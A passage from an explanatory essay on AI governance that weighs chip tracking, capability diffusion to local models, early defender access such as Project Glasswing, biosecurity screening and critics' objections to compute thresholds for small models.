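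If someone trains a dangerous model anyway, Barnett thinks control may already be lost. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks that preventing the training is far easier than controlling the model afterwards, and that releasing such a model would be almost impossible to reverse.

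Barnett recommends that governments start now by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor what chips do. They could also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offer those buyers cloud access instead. Barnett describes the costs of these measures as relatively small. But moving small buyers to the cloud would remove the main benefit of local models for people who use them to keep their prompts private. If the restriction applied only to data-centre chips, these people could keep using gaming cards, but so could anyone trying to avoid oversight.

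Barnett argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. This is a good reason to take steps that impose little burden and keep options open, but a weaker reason to take burdensome ones, because it would apply equally in any year, whatever the evidence.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Another approach accepts that capabilities will spread and tries to use the time before they do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is usually some time to use. They describe the performance p that a developer can get for an investment of i dollars as

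p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The inner function, f_h, gives how much computing the money buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from that computing. Both improve as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. One result is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

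The other result, the performance effect, is that the same progress lets a company with a large budget do better than before, so it usually stays ahead and discovers new abilities first. A dangerous ability would then appear first at a leading developer, later at smaller companies and eventually among individuals. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to look for such abilities and warn governments, who could prepare before the abilities spread. Defenders could also use the leading models, which should be better than the attackers' models.

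For local models, the interval depends less on training costs than this suggests, because someone with a gaming card can wait for a developer to publish a good enough model instead of training one. Pilz and colleagues recognise this and urge developers of advanced models to give access only to responsible researchers. On present evidence, the wait is roughly 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one graphics card, but a single company could shorten it by publishing its weights early.

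Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This gave the selected organisations a head start of about two months. They had longer to prepare for attackers using downloaded models, because open models were still six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October.

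It is hard to tell how much this helped. An Epoch AI review found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the head start may have helped them less than the jump in hacking ability suggests.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to fix it, and then millions of people have to install the fix. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox worked in the time before this was done. An early-access program works best for organisations that can update their systems quickly. A hospital with old equipment, or a small business with no technical staff, may still be exposed when the capability reaches laptops.

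Other defences don't involve AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and governments can control laboratory equipment. Both make it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon, wherever the model runs. The costs fall on those companies and their lawful customers, rather than on everyone who uses a small model.

### Whether some capabilities should not spread

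Critics of controls on small models argue that the burden would fall mostly on harmless users. Ansari cites a warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to catch dangerous small systems would disrupt a lot of ordinary academic and business work. This could easily happen under the MIRI draft, which would require approval for $11,000 projects. Rules that cost the same for every developer also favour large companies, which can spread the expense over more customers. Ansari adds that powerful firms could use control over computing to hold back open-source competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it.

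Enforcing rules on a laptop also puts its owner's privacy at risk, because every method requires someone to know what is on the laptop or how the owner uses it.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour attackers so strongly that even a well-prepared society couldn't protect itself at a reasonable cost. They give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could do great damage first. Pilz and colleagues, who generally favour preparation, agree that governments may have to restrict a few such capabilities. They point out that even an excellent protein model might not be enough to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

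This reply is convincing for a capability that could kill very large numbers of people and that no one can defend against. It doesn't justify the same restrictions on models that help with scams or ordinary hacking, where banks, software companies and the police can do something about the harm. It is hard to write a rule that separates the two, and training compute is a poor basis for one. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and at the chip prices used here that much compute would cost a little over $100.
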